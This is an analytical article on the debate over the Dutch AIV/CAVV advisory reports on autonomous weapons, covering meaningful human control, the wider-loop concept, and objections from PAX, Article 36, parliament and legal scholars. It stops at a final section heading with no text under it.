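# Criticism of the Dutch advisory reports on autonomous weapons, 2015 and 2021

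## The two Dutch reports and the organisations that answered them

An autonomous weapon finds and attacks targets without a person choosing each one. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva since May 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The Netherlands took part from early on, and in 2015 its government asked two standing advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV, for a joint opinion. They delivered *Autonomous Weapon Systems: The Need for Meaningful Human Control* that October and a second report, *Autonomous weapon systems*, in December 2021.

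The peace organisation PAX, its partners abroad and several Dutch members of parliament criticised the first report, and the government replied in writing. All sides agreed that people must keep "meaningful human control" over weapons, meaning enough control to make a weapon's use acceptable. They disagreed about how much control that is and when people must exercise it.

### The councils and the ministers' questions

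The Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign policy, defence and development cooperation. The Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law (CAVV) advises the government on international law. For the 2015 report, the two bodies formed a joint committee with four members from each, led by Marcel Urlings, a retired lieutenant general and AIV member.

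On 7 April 2015, the foreign minister, Bert Koenders, and the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, requested the first report. Their request began with two weapons the Dutch forces already had: the Goalkeeper, a gun system that protects frigates against incoming missiles, and the Patriot surface-to-air missile. Operators can let both work largely automatically when a threat leaves little time to react. The ministers wrote that fully autonomous weapons with artificial intelligence did not yet exist but were "no longer a fanciful idea". The government had told parliament in November 2013 that the Dutch armed forces were not developing such systems and had no plans to.

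The ministers put five questions:

1. What role can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within weapons, play in military action now and later?
2. How might accountability change, and can meaningful human control or some other concept help?
3. In 2013, in a report on armed drones, the CAVV had found that the same law governs every weapon, autonomous or not. Does the new debate give reason to amend that view?
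4. What do the councils think of the UN Special Rapporteur's call for a moratorium on developing fully autonomous weapons?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

The Special Rapporteur in the fourth question was Christof Heyns, who reported to the UN Human Rights Council on unlawful killings. In April 2013 he had asked states to suspend at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition and use of "lethal autonomous robots" until they agreed on an international framework. The councils advised against such a moratorium, which differs from a permanent ban.

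The ministers wanted the advice in time for the autumn budget debate. The AIV adopted the text on 2 October 2015 and the CAVV ten days later. The councils chose to look mainly at the next ten years and only briefly beyond.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers commonly classify weapons by the human's role in the "loop", the process of selecting and attacking a target. These two steps are a weapon's critical functions. The ability to refuel itself in flight does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon, because refuelling is not a critical function. The AIV/CAVV report uses a three-part scheme that it credits to the American analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz.

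With a person *in the loop*, that person selects the target and the weapon attacks it. The Tomahawk cruise missile is one example. Operators can redirect its latest version in flight, but they cannot redirect a "fire-and-forget" missile. Both fall in this category because a person selected the target.

With a person *on the loop*, the weapon picks individual targets of a known type while an operator watches and can step in. The councils give the Goalkeeper and the Patriot as examples. An engagement may still end so quickly that the operator cannot prevent a mistaken attack and can only shut the system down afterwards.

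When a person is *out of the loop*, nobody can halt an attack once the weapon is active. The councils knew of only a few such weapons in service. Their main example was the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that attacks radar installations.

Their definition of an autonomous weapon covers only this last category. It requires that the weapon selects and attacks targets without human intervention, that the targets match criteria people have set beforehand, that a person has decided to deploy the weapon, and that no person can stop the attack after launch. The fourth requirement excludes the Goalkeeper and the Patriot, even when they run automatically, because their operators can still intervene.

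The councils wrote that their definition reflected those of Human Rights Watch, the International Committee of the Red Cross, Heyns and the US Department of Defense. The Red Cross definition, at least, is only a loose match, because it covers any weapon with autonomy in its critical functions and does not require that the attack be impossible to stop. The cabinet nevertheless quotes it and calls it comparable in Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2016), the parliamentary record of the government's written answers.

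### The Harpy and the wider loop

The councils added their own distinction to the usual scheme. In the *narrow loop*, an autonomous weapon itself selects and attacks a specific target. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process, in which people decide what to attack, with which weapons, and within what limits.

For that process the councils relied on NATO's procedure, which has six steps:

1. The commander sets the objectives.
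2. Staff draw up and rank the targets. The legal principle of distinction governs this step: forces may attack only military objectives.
3. Staff match the available weapons to the targets.
4. The commander decides and assigns forces. Proportionality weighs heavily here, so staff estimate the harm to civilians and compare it with the military advantage.
5. Units plan the mission and carry it out, taking precautions to spare civilians.
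6. Commanders and staff assess the results.

In the Tweede Kamer record, the cabinet explained to parliament that an autonomous weapon goes into action at the end of the fifth step. People make all the earlier decisions and carry out the assessment that follows.

The Harpy shows how the two loops fit together. Before launch, people set the type of target (enemy radar), the area the weapon may search, and how long it may search. A commander judges whether an attack within those limits would be lawful and orders the launch. The Harpy then flies a search pattern over the area and attacks when its sensors detect a radar that meets the programmed criteria. Nobody knows at launch which radar it will strike, or whether it will find one, and nobody can call the attack off. The narrow loop therefore contains no human, but people in the wider loop have determined nearly everything except the individual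 target and the moment of attack.

From this the councils concluded that an autonomous weapon "does not make any decisions" but carries out human rules in response to signals from its sensors. They did accept that the final decision to use force can come earlier. With a rifle it comes just before the shot, but with a Harpy it comes at deployment, which is too early for PAX to call the control meaningful. The commander must therefore be able to foresee, at least roughly, what the weapon might do, including the chance that it misreads a signal or attacks a false target. This uncertainty matters less where there are only military targets than where civilians are present. In the councils' view, a commander who deploys the weapon in an unsuitable place is accountable for the consequences.

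The term *fully autonomous weapon* also caused trouble throughout the debate because the councils and PAX defined it differently. In 2015 the councils used it for a weapon that leaves people outside even the wider loop, one that would set its own military objective and decide when and where to deploy. They thought it unlikely that anyone would build such a weapon within the next few decades, and could not see why a state would want one. PAX uses the term for any weapon that, once active, selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. A government can therefore reject fully autonomous weapons in the councils' sense and still be free to buy a weapon that PAX wants to prohibit.

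### Three components of meaningful human control

The councils endorsed three components of meaningful control from a primer by Horowitz and Scharre rather than writing their own account. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, had published the primer in March 2015 (CNAS 2015). The councils also adopted the phrase "meaningful human control", which Horowitz and Scharre attribute to supporters of a ban.

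The first component is that people make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. An operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, with no other information, does not meet this standard. But the person who decides does not have to see the target or gather the information themselves. The councils give the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft visible only on the instruments.

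Second, people need enough information about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the use of force within the law. For a Harpy, that would include how reliably it recognises an enemy radar and whether civilians live or work near the places it might strike. The councils wrote that people need more detailed knowledge of this kind to use an autonomous weapon than to use one whose critical functions remain under human control.

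The third component is preparation. Designers build the weapon with human control in mind, engineers test it under realistic conditions, and commanders and operators learn where they can and cannot use it. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to review the legality of a new weapon before they adopt it. The councils wanted this review to cover preparation too, and proposed meaningful human control as a benchmark.

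### The critics and their part in the drafting

PAX is a Dutch peace organisation that first wrote about autonomous weapons in 2011. In April 2013 it founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots with Human Rights Watch and other groups. The campaign seeks a ban on developing, producing and using weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without meaningful human control. According to PAX's *Killer Robots*, the coalition has grown to more than 200 organisations in over 60 countries.

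Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, did much to bring the idea of meaningful human control into the Geneva talks. At the first CCW expert meeting, in May 2014, it proposed that states focus on control over *individual attacks*. *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW*, its account of the meeting, lists Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland as making strong statements to that effect. Article 36 also belongs to the Campaign, and spoke as a member in *An urgent priority for humanity*, its 2015 statement to the CCW.

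Human Rights Watch entered the Dutch discussion mainly through reports it wrote for a worldwide readership with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. One of these, *Mind the Gap*, dealt with accountability. At parliament's request, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016) replied to it in *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, the same letter in which they replied to the councils. Members of the liberal party D66 later cited another, *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, when they questioned the ministers about the wider loop.

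Some of these critics had given the councils their views before the report was adopted. The joint committee consulted four outside experts, including Miriam Struyk, PAX's programme director for security and disarmament. The other three were an ethicist from Delft, a cognitive scientist from Tilburg and a researcher at the Dutch applied research institute TNO. In June 2015, during the drafting, PAX (2015) also sent the councils a policy brief that argued for a ban. Struyk then signed a critical reply in the newspaper *NRC* on 3 November, within weeks of the report's adoption.

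The councils cite Article 36's papers in the report and use its list of what weakens human control: a longer operation, a wider area, broader target criteria, and more people or objects nearby that might match those criteria. Article 36's example is a weapon that recognises vehicles by heat and shape and might attack a school bus in a populated area. The councils also describe Article 36's view that control over individual attacks is what matters, but in the next sentence they say they prefer to look at control over the whole targeting process.

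Two doctoral researchers, Merel Ekelhof and Dan Saxon, attended the committee's meetings as observers. Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert reported that their ministries were paying for a doctorate, begun in early 2015, on meaningful human control at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. Ekelhof completed her dissertation on human control and targeting there in 2019, and the Dutch government's *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022) lists it among the research the cabinet had financed. The AIV/CAVV consulted Ekelhof again for the second report, in a personal capacity, together with Daan Kayser of PAX.

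In a statement at the CCW in November 2015, PAX (2015) welcomed the ministers' decision to seek advice but was very critical of some of the findings.

### The sequence of documents

- October 2015: the councils adopted and published the first report.
- November 2015: PAX (2015) published its response, which objected to the definitions, the Dutch focus and a lack of urgency.
- 4 March 2016: the cabinet responded and adopted the councils' definition along with the wider loop.
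- April 2016: PAX criticised the cabinet's response in a second paper, PAX's *Killer robots* (2016).
- 30 May 2016: the ministers answered written questions that members of five parties had sent on 22 April.
- 30 June 2020: the government asked for an update. In AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems* it referred to the councils' own advice to review the report after five years, to rapid advances in robotics and artificial intelligence, and to new insights from the international talks.
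- 3 December 2021: the councils issued the second report, which called for an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. The ministers received it five days later.
- 17 June 2022: the cabinet responded to the second report, two months after the date that the Dutch government had given parliament in March.

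## Is a human decision before launch enough control?

The main dispute over the 2015 report is about when people need to exercise control. The councils thought people could keep meaningful human control over an autonomous weapon through what they decide before launch. PAX and its partners want people to have that control when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

### Control through limits set in advance

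The AIV/CAVV report treats the choice of weapon and the limits on its targets, search area and search time as human control, even if nobody can stop the attack after launch. The councils thought people have more control over a weapon used briefly for a narrow task in simple surroundings, because it is fairly predictable, than over a complex weapon that travels for a long time through surroundings that change quickly. They therefore expected autonomous weapons to meet the legal requirements mostly at sea, under water, in the air and in thinly populated areas.

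The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of experts that favours a ban, had asked for more than a human decision before launch. In a 2014 statement that the councils quote, it said that a commander should be fully aware of the situation in the target area, able to react to changes, and able to suspend or abort the attack quickly. The councils replied that people have used weapons without perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons let anyone redirect a projectile or call off an attack. They took this point from Horowitz and Scharre.

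The comparison with a catapult is a good answer to ICRAC, whose standard would rule out an ordinary artillery shell, but it is a weaker defence of the Harpy. A catapult's crew aim at a particular place and the stone lands within seconds, whereas a Harpy searches for a target that nobody has picked out. The councils themselves say that people lose control as the search gets longer.

Heyns gave the councils some support. According to their summary of his comments at the CCW in April 2015, he referred to the argument that preset limits are a form of control, because whoever programs a weapon for a clearly defined area and a limited period has already assessed military necessity and proportionality. Heyns thought this interpretation was potentially useful and wanted states to develop the concept further. He did not say that such limits are always enough, and he also held that the law assumes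 a human decides whether to carry out an attack.

### PAX: "de loop als loophole"

Under the heading "de loop als loophole" ("the loop as a loophole"), PAX (2015) objected that the councils' definitions extended "the loop" from the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets to the whole targeting process. PAX argued that the councils had placed human control so early in that process that people no longer controlled selection or attack.

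PAX also used one of the councils' findings against them. The councils had written that for at least ten years people would have to judge distinction, proportionality and precaution, because weapons could not. PAX concluded that people therefore need control over the critical functions. The councils instead concluded that people must make these judgements before launch.

PAX wrote that readers of the report get the feeling that the councils have defined the problem away. Existing autonomous weapons count as controlled, and the uncontrolled ones are weapons that no state is likely to want. The criticism is partly fair. None of the autonomous weapons in service that the councils mention fails their test, though they did describe conditions in which control weakens or disappears.

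In its April 2016 paper, PAX asked how wide the limits on an autonomous weapon may be. It asked whether the weapon may attack targets within one street, one city or a whole country, and whether it may do so for an hour, a day or a month. It also asked whether "everyone in uniform" or "all men over 16" is an acceptable description of a target.

As a partial answer, the councils would allow an autonomous weapon to be used only where it is almost certain that the attack will respect the law of war. A commander could not lawfully program a weapon to attack all men over 16, for example, because many of them are civilians. But the councils set no maximum area or duration, and gave no method for working one out.

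In Geneva the same month, PAX (2016) rejected the report's definitions and the government's positive response, and asked states to affirm that people must control a weapon's capacity to select and attack targets. But it welcomed the debate the report had started and urged other states to hold their own.

### The tank that moves after launch

One of PAX's examples is an enemy tank that moves into a populated area after the weapon has been launched.

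Suppose a commander launches a weapon that searches for tanks and that nobody can call back. At launch, the only enemy tank in the search area is in open country, and the commander has good reason to expect no harm to civilians. During the search, the tank drives into a town inside the search area. It is still a lawful military target and matches the programmed criteria. But there are now civilians around it, so an attack that was proportionate at launch may have become unlawful, and the weapon cannot judge whether it has.

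The councils explained that the law requires attackers to cancel an attack once it becomes clear that the harm to civilians will be excessive. They wrote that over the next ten years autonomous weapons would be unable to judge this in the vast majority of cases. A commander who cannot cancel the attack must therefore rule out such harm in advance.

Sometimes the commander can draw the search area so that it contains no town, or keep the search too short for the tank to reach one. At 30 kilometres an hour, a tank covers 5 kilometres in ten minutes and 180 kilometres in six hours. If the nearest town is 20 kilometres away, the tank could reach it during a six-hour search but not during a ten-minute one.

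PAX's other examples are harder to deal with. Fleeing civilians may move towards the target, even if the area was empty at launch. Limiting the weapon's search area does not keep them out, so the commander can reduce this risk only by shortening the search or choosing a place that civilians are unlikely to reach. Enemy troops may also surrender, anywhere and within seconds. The councils wrote that no weapon in the foreseeable future will be able to tell a fighting soldier from one who has surrendered. This seems inconsistent with their description of a South Korean sentry robot that recognises raised arms and holds its fire.

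Ordinary weapons carry some of the same risk. A gun crew cannot recall a shell if the soldiers it is about to hit put up their hands. But a shell is in the air for a short time, while an autonomous weapon may search for hours. PAX went too far when it concluded that limits set in advance can never be enough. Its examples support only the claim that such limits must be tight to work, and tighter when the situation can change faster.

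### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

The councils knew of a stricter test and chose not to adopt it. *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a collection of Article 36's statements from the Geneva talks that April, urged states to require meaningful human control "over every individual attack". Article 36 argued that the law of war addresses people, who must apply its rules to each attack according to the circumstances.

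An attack in this sense can include several uses of force, so the test does not obviously require a separate decision for every shot. But an attack must be limited enough in time and space for a commander to gather and assess the information needed to judge its risk to civilians, its military usefulness and its lawfulness. Article 36 feared that with more autonomous weapons the notion of "an attack" would expand until commanders could no longer do this.

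The one reason the councils gave for looking at the whole targeting process instead was that the human intent to use lethal force plays a vital role in it. That is a reason to include the earlier steps, but it does not explain why control over them could replace control over the attack. Article 36 had not denied that people also make important decisions before the attack.

In practice the two tests may often give the same result. A commander who sends a Harpy over a small stretch of sea for a few minutes, knowing what ships are there, could arguably pass both. If the commander sends it over a whole province for a day, Article 36 would say this is too large to count as one attack under human control. The councils would also see greater risks and call for restraint, but they had no rule against it.

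Article 36 was not entirely clear about how much autonomy its own test allows. At the same talks, it asked whether anyone wants systems that fire without a human "pulling the trigger or pressing the button". It expected the discussion to end in a ban on fully autonomous weapons, by which it meant weapons that do not allow meaningful human control. If the test requires a human to fire the weapon, even the short search at sea might fail. Article 36 does not appear to have published a response to the Dutch report.

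In the 2016 paper that D66 cited, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic did not respond to it either. They wrote the paper for all CCW delegates and never mention the councils. They quote the Netherlands only once, for a 2015 statement in Geneva that meaningful human control is an important concept. Their general position is still incompatible with the councils' approach, because they want people to control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

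They support this partly with a comparison to a 2007 judgment of the International Court of Justice. The court held that a state is responsible for an armed group's crimes only if it had effective control over each operation in which the group committed them, not just general control over the group's actions. The comparison is loose because the court was deciding when a state answers for other people's conduct, not how an army must control its own weapons.

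Landmines are a closer comparison. People choose where to lay a mine, but the victim sets it off. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits these anti-personnel mines but does not cover mines that a soldier detonates by remote control. Human Rights Watch and the clinic take this as evidence that human control was a key factor in the ban. When members of the Socialist Party raised a similar point in the Dutch parliament, the ministers replied that states had banned mines because of their effects, such as a failure to distinguish between soldiers and civilians, and not because of a lack of human control. These two reasons are hard to separate, because a mine cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians and no person is there to do so when it explodes.

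### The ministers' answers of May 2016

The Tweede Kamer record contains the government's most detailed defence of control before launch. Socialist Party members asked whether people could limit their control to programming the weapon, choosing targets and deciding when to activate it. The ministers answered that the critical phase, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets, may in principle be autonomous, provided that people have enough control before and after it and the use complies with international law. They added that, with current technology, anyone could lawfully use such a weapon in very few situations.

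The same members asked whether the ministers agreed that control at the moment of selection and attack is crucial. The ministers did not, and pointed out that weapons which select and attack targets themselves already exist. This is a poor argument, because their existence does not show that people have enough control over them. The ministers also said that what matters is careful human judgement beforehand and accountability afterwards. Accountability may make commanders more careful, but it cannot stop an attack that has started to go wrong.

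Another question from the Socialist Party resembled PAX's tank example. Its members asked where meaningful control ends if a weapon stays in the air for a long time and circumstances change, and requested an example if possible. The ministers replied that commanders do not use a weapon they judge unsuitable, for instance because circumstances may change. They gave no example and said they could not draw an exact line because every situation is different. They told D66, which had cited PAX's criticism, that the commander also considers whether there are enough safeguards for civilians in rapidly changing conditions.

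In principle, these answers cover the tank example, because a commander who cannot rule out that the tank will drive into town should not launch the weapon. They do not cover PAX's question about area and duration, whether streets or countries, hours or months, which the ministers left to the commander's judgement in each case.

D66 also pointed out that military planners sometimes work with incomplete or wrong intelligence, and asked whether people should still be able to intervene during an attack. The ministers said no, in line with their definition, but added that a weapons review should check for sufficient control in the wider loop. They did not address the problem of wrong intelligence, which is serious for their position because a commander can decide carefully and still launch on information that turns out to be false ten minutes later.

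D66 also asked why the government had chosen this view of control while the CCW was still discussing the concept and might agree on a narrower one. The ministers referred to an earlier answer, in which they had described the targeting process and said that states should discuss the wider loop internationally. They had not explained there why a narrower view would be worse.

#### Does "each attack" concede the point?

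Members of the green party GroenLinks asked whether the government could imagine weapons that attack several times without meaningful human control. The ministers answered that they could not. They wrote that several attacks by one weapon are essentially no different from several attacks by several weapons, and that there must be meaningful human control "at each attack".

The ministers accepted the wording of Article 36's test but meant something else by it. They had already said that people can exercise the necessary control before the critical phase. A Harpy destroys itself when it strikes, so one launch decision leads to one attack at most. For a weapon that can strike repeatedly, the ministers did not say whether a person must make a new decision before each strike or whether a single decision at launch covers them all. If one decision is enough, the phrase "each attack" adds little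 to the councils' position. The ministers also set no limits on the time and space that one attack may cover, although those limits are the most important part of Article 36's test.

#### What the Red Cross had said

PAX had accused the ministers of ignoring the Red Cross's advice to keep control over the critical functions. GroenLinks asked whether the Dutch definition allowed more autonomy than the Red Cross recommended. In reply, the ministers quoted a Red Cross statement that it "remains unclear" whether control during development and deployment can make up for little or no control while the weapon operates.

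So PAX had overstated the Red Cross's position at the time. But the quotation gave the ministers little support, because the Red Cross had left open whether earlier control is sufficient, while the government had already decided that it can be. Human Rights Watch and the clinic note that in April 2015 the Red Cross had also observed broad agreement among states that people must keep control over the critical functions.

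### Killing and human dignity

PAX mainly objected that handing over the decision to kill to an autonomous weapon means handing over morality. It argued that this harms the dignity of the people under attack, the soldiers, and those in whose name the soldiers act. PAX doubted that such weapons could ever obey the law of war, but held that a person should decide about life and death even if the weapons obeyed it and never made a mistake.

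Human Rights Watch and the clinic similarly argue that a person who chooses a human target can feel empathy and hold back, while a machine cannot understand what a life is worth. The councils had considered this view in their report and countered it by citing the American law professor Rosa Brooks, who points out that humans, not robots, invented torture and planned the Holocaust.

The councils concluded that ethical issues "will not give rise to any serious problems" as long as people keep meaningful control. In their view, a person in the wider loop makes a balanced decision to use the weapon, so the use of lethal force is intentional even though the weapon selects the target. They added that autonomous weapons under such control could help prevent civilian casualties.

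Whether this answers PAX depends on what dignity requires. A commander who launches a weapon to search for targets has decided to use lethal force, but has not considered the particular attack or the people it will kill. This is enough if dignity requires only the decision to use force, but not if it requires a person to consider the attack or its victims. A very strict version of the second requirement would also rule out long-range artillery, whose crews often know nothing about the individuals they hit. PAX did not go that far. It wrote that a person must take the final decision or at least control it in a meaningful way. The dignity objection therefore depends, like the others, on when people must exercise control. The councils' conclusion also depends on the answer to that question, so it cannot settle it.

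D66 asked the ministers whether it is ethically justifiable to kill people without the direct involvement of another person. The ministers repeated the councils' reasoning and called for great restraint in using highly autonomous weapons. They wrote that "not problematic" does not mean "always good". They favoured a public debate but did not discuss dignity.

### Legal scholarship on the Dutch approach

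The councils' approach had some basis in earlier scholarship. They relied for NATO's targeting process on a 2015 paper by Mark Roorda, whose title describes the process as "ensuring human control". The most direct scholarly criticism came from Amoroso and Tamburrini in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, a report published by ICRAC in 2019. Both are members of ICRAC, whose standard the councils had rejected. They discuss the Dutch report by name and cite Roorda and a 2018 article by Ekelhof for the same approach.

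Amoroso and Tamburrini call the wider-loop approach "overly permissive". They see some use for it in *deliberate targeting*, where the attacker already knows that a target exists and where it is, but find it largely unhelpful in *dynamic targeting*, where the weapon looks for targets of opportunity. In their view, the problem is greatest where civilians are present. A state has a duty of care towards them, but its soldiers can no longer influence what happens after launch. This is especially serious for weapons like the Harpy, which can circle for a long time while conditions on the ground change.

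They also fault the Dutch for applying one formula to every weapon and every use. This is only partly fair, since the councils did distinguish between open sea and crowded cities. But the councils left it to commanders to apply the distinction, whereas Amoroso and Tamburrini want states to agree on rules:

| Division of tasks | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|
| A person selects the target and starts the attack | As the general rule |
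| A program suggests targets and a person chooses | As the general rule |
| A program selects a target and a person must approve | For targets known in advance, or in places without civilians, such as deserts and the high seas |
| A program selects and attacks, and a person can stop it | For purely defensive systems, such as those against incoming rockets |
| A program selects and attacks within limits set before launch | Not allowed, with a narrow exception |

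The last row describes an autonomous weapon in the councils' sense. The exception applies if the area and time are so tightly limited that a person still clearly chooses the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of several missiles that are fired at a particular line of tanks and divide the targets among themselves. In such a case, they agree with the councils that a decision before launch can be enough. In PAX's example, they would normally have a person check just before the strike whether the tank was still in open country.

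They do not extend the exception to the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets within a box drawn by its operator. The councils had listed it among the weapons that share most of the Harpy's characteristics. An early version worked only in this autonomous mode, which did not fit the British rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a modification that would let a person select the target with a laser.

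Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude from this that even some armed forces that use such weapons do not accept autonomy in attack. The councils could cite the same case in their defence, since the British judged the weapon unsuited to the situation and restricted its use. But the solution was to have a person control which target was selected, which is what PAX had asked for.

In March 2019 the Red Cross also took a position on the question it had left open in 2016. It told the CCW, in a statement that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, that "human control in the wider loop" does not adequately capture what the law of war requires.

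## The rejection of a moratorium and the reliance on existing law

The councils advised against the moratorium that Heyns had proposed. They reasoned that if commanders can control an autonomous weapon through their decisions before launch, states have less reason to write new rules for it. They called a moratorium inexpedient, because existing law was adequate, and unfeasible, because states could neither agree on one nor enforce it. PAX disputed both conclusions, and members of parliament raised many of its objections with the ministers.

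### The councils' reasons

The AIV/CAVV report lists three categories of weapons that the law of war already prohibits: those that cannot be directed solely at military targets, those that cause unnecessary suffering, and those whose effects cannot be controlled. A weapon does not fall into any of these categories just because it is autonomous. The councils expected that for at least ten years, and probably for decades, people in the wider loop would judge whether each use was lawful, and courts could hold them liable. They therefore saw no reason to expect unlawful or unethical technology in the coming decade. They also wanted research to continue, because much of it has civilian uses and states need to understand the weapons they are discussing.

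The councils' first practical objection was that civilian software, such as a driverless car's, may have much in common with weapon software. They also found it hard to judge whether a program is lawful before somebody combines it with weapon hardware. States had not agreed on definitions, so the councils asked, "a moratorium on what?" They knew of only five states that had supported a moratorium or a ban at the CCW meeting in April 2015: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

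The councils thought a moratorium would be even harder to enforce. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to develop them, and international inspectors can look for plutonium and uranium. But anyone can use a programming language, and inspectors checking for autonomous weapons would need access to civilian companies as well as armies. The councils doubted that many states would accept this.

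The argument from civilian technology works better against a moratorium on research and development than against one on buying weapons. Heyns's list of activities to suspend did not mention research or software development, although the ministers had told the councils that he proposed a moratorium on development. A ministry of defence knows whether it is buying a missile that searches for its own targets, wherever the software came from. Other states would still find it difficult to check, because they cannot tell from the outside whether an operator can intervene.

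One possible answer to the question "a moratorium on what?" was fully autonomous weapons, as the councils defined them. The councils saw no reason for any state to want these weapons, so a moratorium would not have deprived the Dutch armed forces of any weapon they needed. The cabinet told parliament that it wanted to prevent anyone from ever developing or using them, yet it rejected a moratorium on them as technically and politically unfeasible. Such a moratorium would not have satisfied PAX, because it would not have covered the Harpy. In 2021, however, the councils came to support an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons.

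### PAX's case for acting before deployment

PAX's first reaction was fairly conciliatory. Gruiters, its general director, and Struyk, the leader of its programme on killer robots, wrote in the *NRC* of 3 November 2015 that an interview with Urlings had shocked them because it suggested that the Dutch army should be able to buy killer robots. After studying the report, they decided that things were "not as bad". The councils agreed with PAX that weapons without meaningful human control were undesirable. According to Gruiters and Struyk, the councils relied on the law of war and on following developments closely to prevent such weapons, while PAX considered an international ban the most realistic way. The two sides agreed on less than this suggests, because they did not mean the same weapons.

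In its fuller response later that month, PAX was less friendly. It thought the report read as if it had been written to support a position already held. PAX argued for precaution, writing that when in doubt, you brake. Many researchers considered the dangers large and possibly uncontrollable, and states could still set limits before armies had the weapons. PAX quoted former Dutch foreign minister Frans Timmermans, who had said in 2012 that throughout military history armies had deployed new weapons first and people had asked about the rules afterwards.

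PAX also pointed to the treaties on cluster munitions, anti-personnel mines, blinding lasers, and biological and chemical weapons. The law of war already limited the use of all these weapons, but states still thought specific prohibitions were necessary. The blinding laser is the best precedent for PAX's argument because states banned it in 1995, before armies commonly used it, although it was easier to define than an autonomous weapon. The other treaties followed long use, which supports the complaint that rules come too late but does not show that states can agree on a ban in advance.

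New weapons technology tends to arrive in small steps, and the American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman concluded from this that such technology is hard to regulate. Heyns feared that the same small steps could lead to a dangerous situation without anyone noticing, and wanted states to take stock early. The councils accepted that human control might eventually erode in this way, but preferred to watch developments and reconsider a moratorium if necessary.

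Members of the Socialist Party asked why there was no need to slow the trend towards autonomy, since it might become impossible to stop. According to the Tweede Kamer record, the ministers replied that they saw no reason for restrictions as long as people kept meaningful control. They added that restrictions would probably be ineffective and would "undoubtedly" harm civilian developments, such as self-driving cars and autonomous systems in health care. They did not explain how a restriction on using or buying weapons would harm these developments.

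### Ten years, five years and the researchers' letter

PAX thought that the councils' ten-year horizon and their advice to review the report after five years showed a lack of urgency. In an open letter in July 2015, researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. They expected that autonomous weapons could be deployed "within years, not decades". PAX put the number of researchers who had signed at 3,000 and found it strange that the councils had dismissed their estimate.

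The councils had mentioned the letter twice, but only for its call for a ban, and they did not discuss the estimate. The estimate does not contradict their own forecast, however. The researchers gave the example of armed quadcopters that search for and kill people who meet preset criteria. If nobody can call such a quadcopter back, it is an autonomous weapon in the councils' sense, and the councils thought that a few of those already existed. They expected it to take decades before a weapon could set its own military objective. The researchers' warning therefore mattered most for the question of whether the weapons of the next ten years needed new rules.

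In its April 2016 paper, PAX added an observation from Silicon Valley that people overestimate what new technology can do in three years and underestimate what it can do in ten. It also cited the chairman of the arms company BAE Systems, who had described autonomous weapons as lacking responsibility and knowing no mercy.

The ministers answered GroenLinks that people often underestimate or overestimate technological change, so they had sought advice. That is reasonable, but it does not favour waiting over acting. Labour members asked how the government would avoid finding out after five years that it had waited too long. D66 asked which criteria the government would use for the review and whether it could hold the review earlier. The ministers promised to respond in time, to bring the review forward if necessary, and to consider all relevant angles, but they named no development that would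 prompt an earlier review.

The government requested the new advice four years and eight months after the first report. In a note that the Tweede Kamer published during its 2020–2021 session, the D66 member Salima Belhaj acknowledged that the cabinet had taken steps, but saw a lack of urgency and wanted concrete measures against fully autonomous weapons "before it is too late".

### Weapons in other hands

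PAX complained that the councils had considered how much autonomy the Netherlands wanted in its weapons, but not what would happen if many countries had such weapons or if someone used them against the Netherlands. It asked about dictatorships, terrorists and other non-state groups, and counted only one sentence on non-state groups in the report. That count is roughly accurate. The councils wrote that groups that ignore international law may well have a lower threshold for using force, but did not develop the point. They discussed proliferation mainly to argue that states could hardly prevent it.

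PAX had less reason to criticise how the councils treated international instability. The councils described a possible "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to each other faster than people can follow. They compared it to 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of almost 10% in American share prices within minutes. They therefore wanted people to make the crucial decisions that might escalate a conflict. They also saw a possible benefit in autonomous missile defences, which can make a surprise attack less attractive. They quoted the researchers' warning against starting an arms race but did not examine the risk of one.

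PAX was also concerned that a state will use force more readily if it does not have to send soldiers, and believed armed drones had already shown this. The councils thought this had not been studied enough. In their view, states could rarely settle a conflict without putting large numbers of troops at risk, so parliaments would probably be no quicker to approve military action. When Socialist Party members raised the same concern, the ministers did not address whether the weapons would make states readier to use force. They replied that there have always been new weapons and that what matters is whether international law permits them.

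Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert wrote that the Dutch armed forces must expect opponents, including non-state groups, to use autonomous weapons against them and must be able to defend themselves. The cabinet therefore took the danger of proliferation seriously, but as a reason for military preparation. A ban would not have removed the danger, because an armed group could still build a crude weapon from civilian parts, as the councils' remarks about freely available technology imply. But it could have stopped participating states from making and exporting more capable weapons, a more limited benefit that neither the councils nor the ministers considered.

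### What a weapons review can catch

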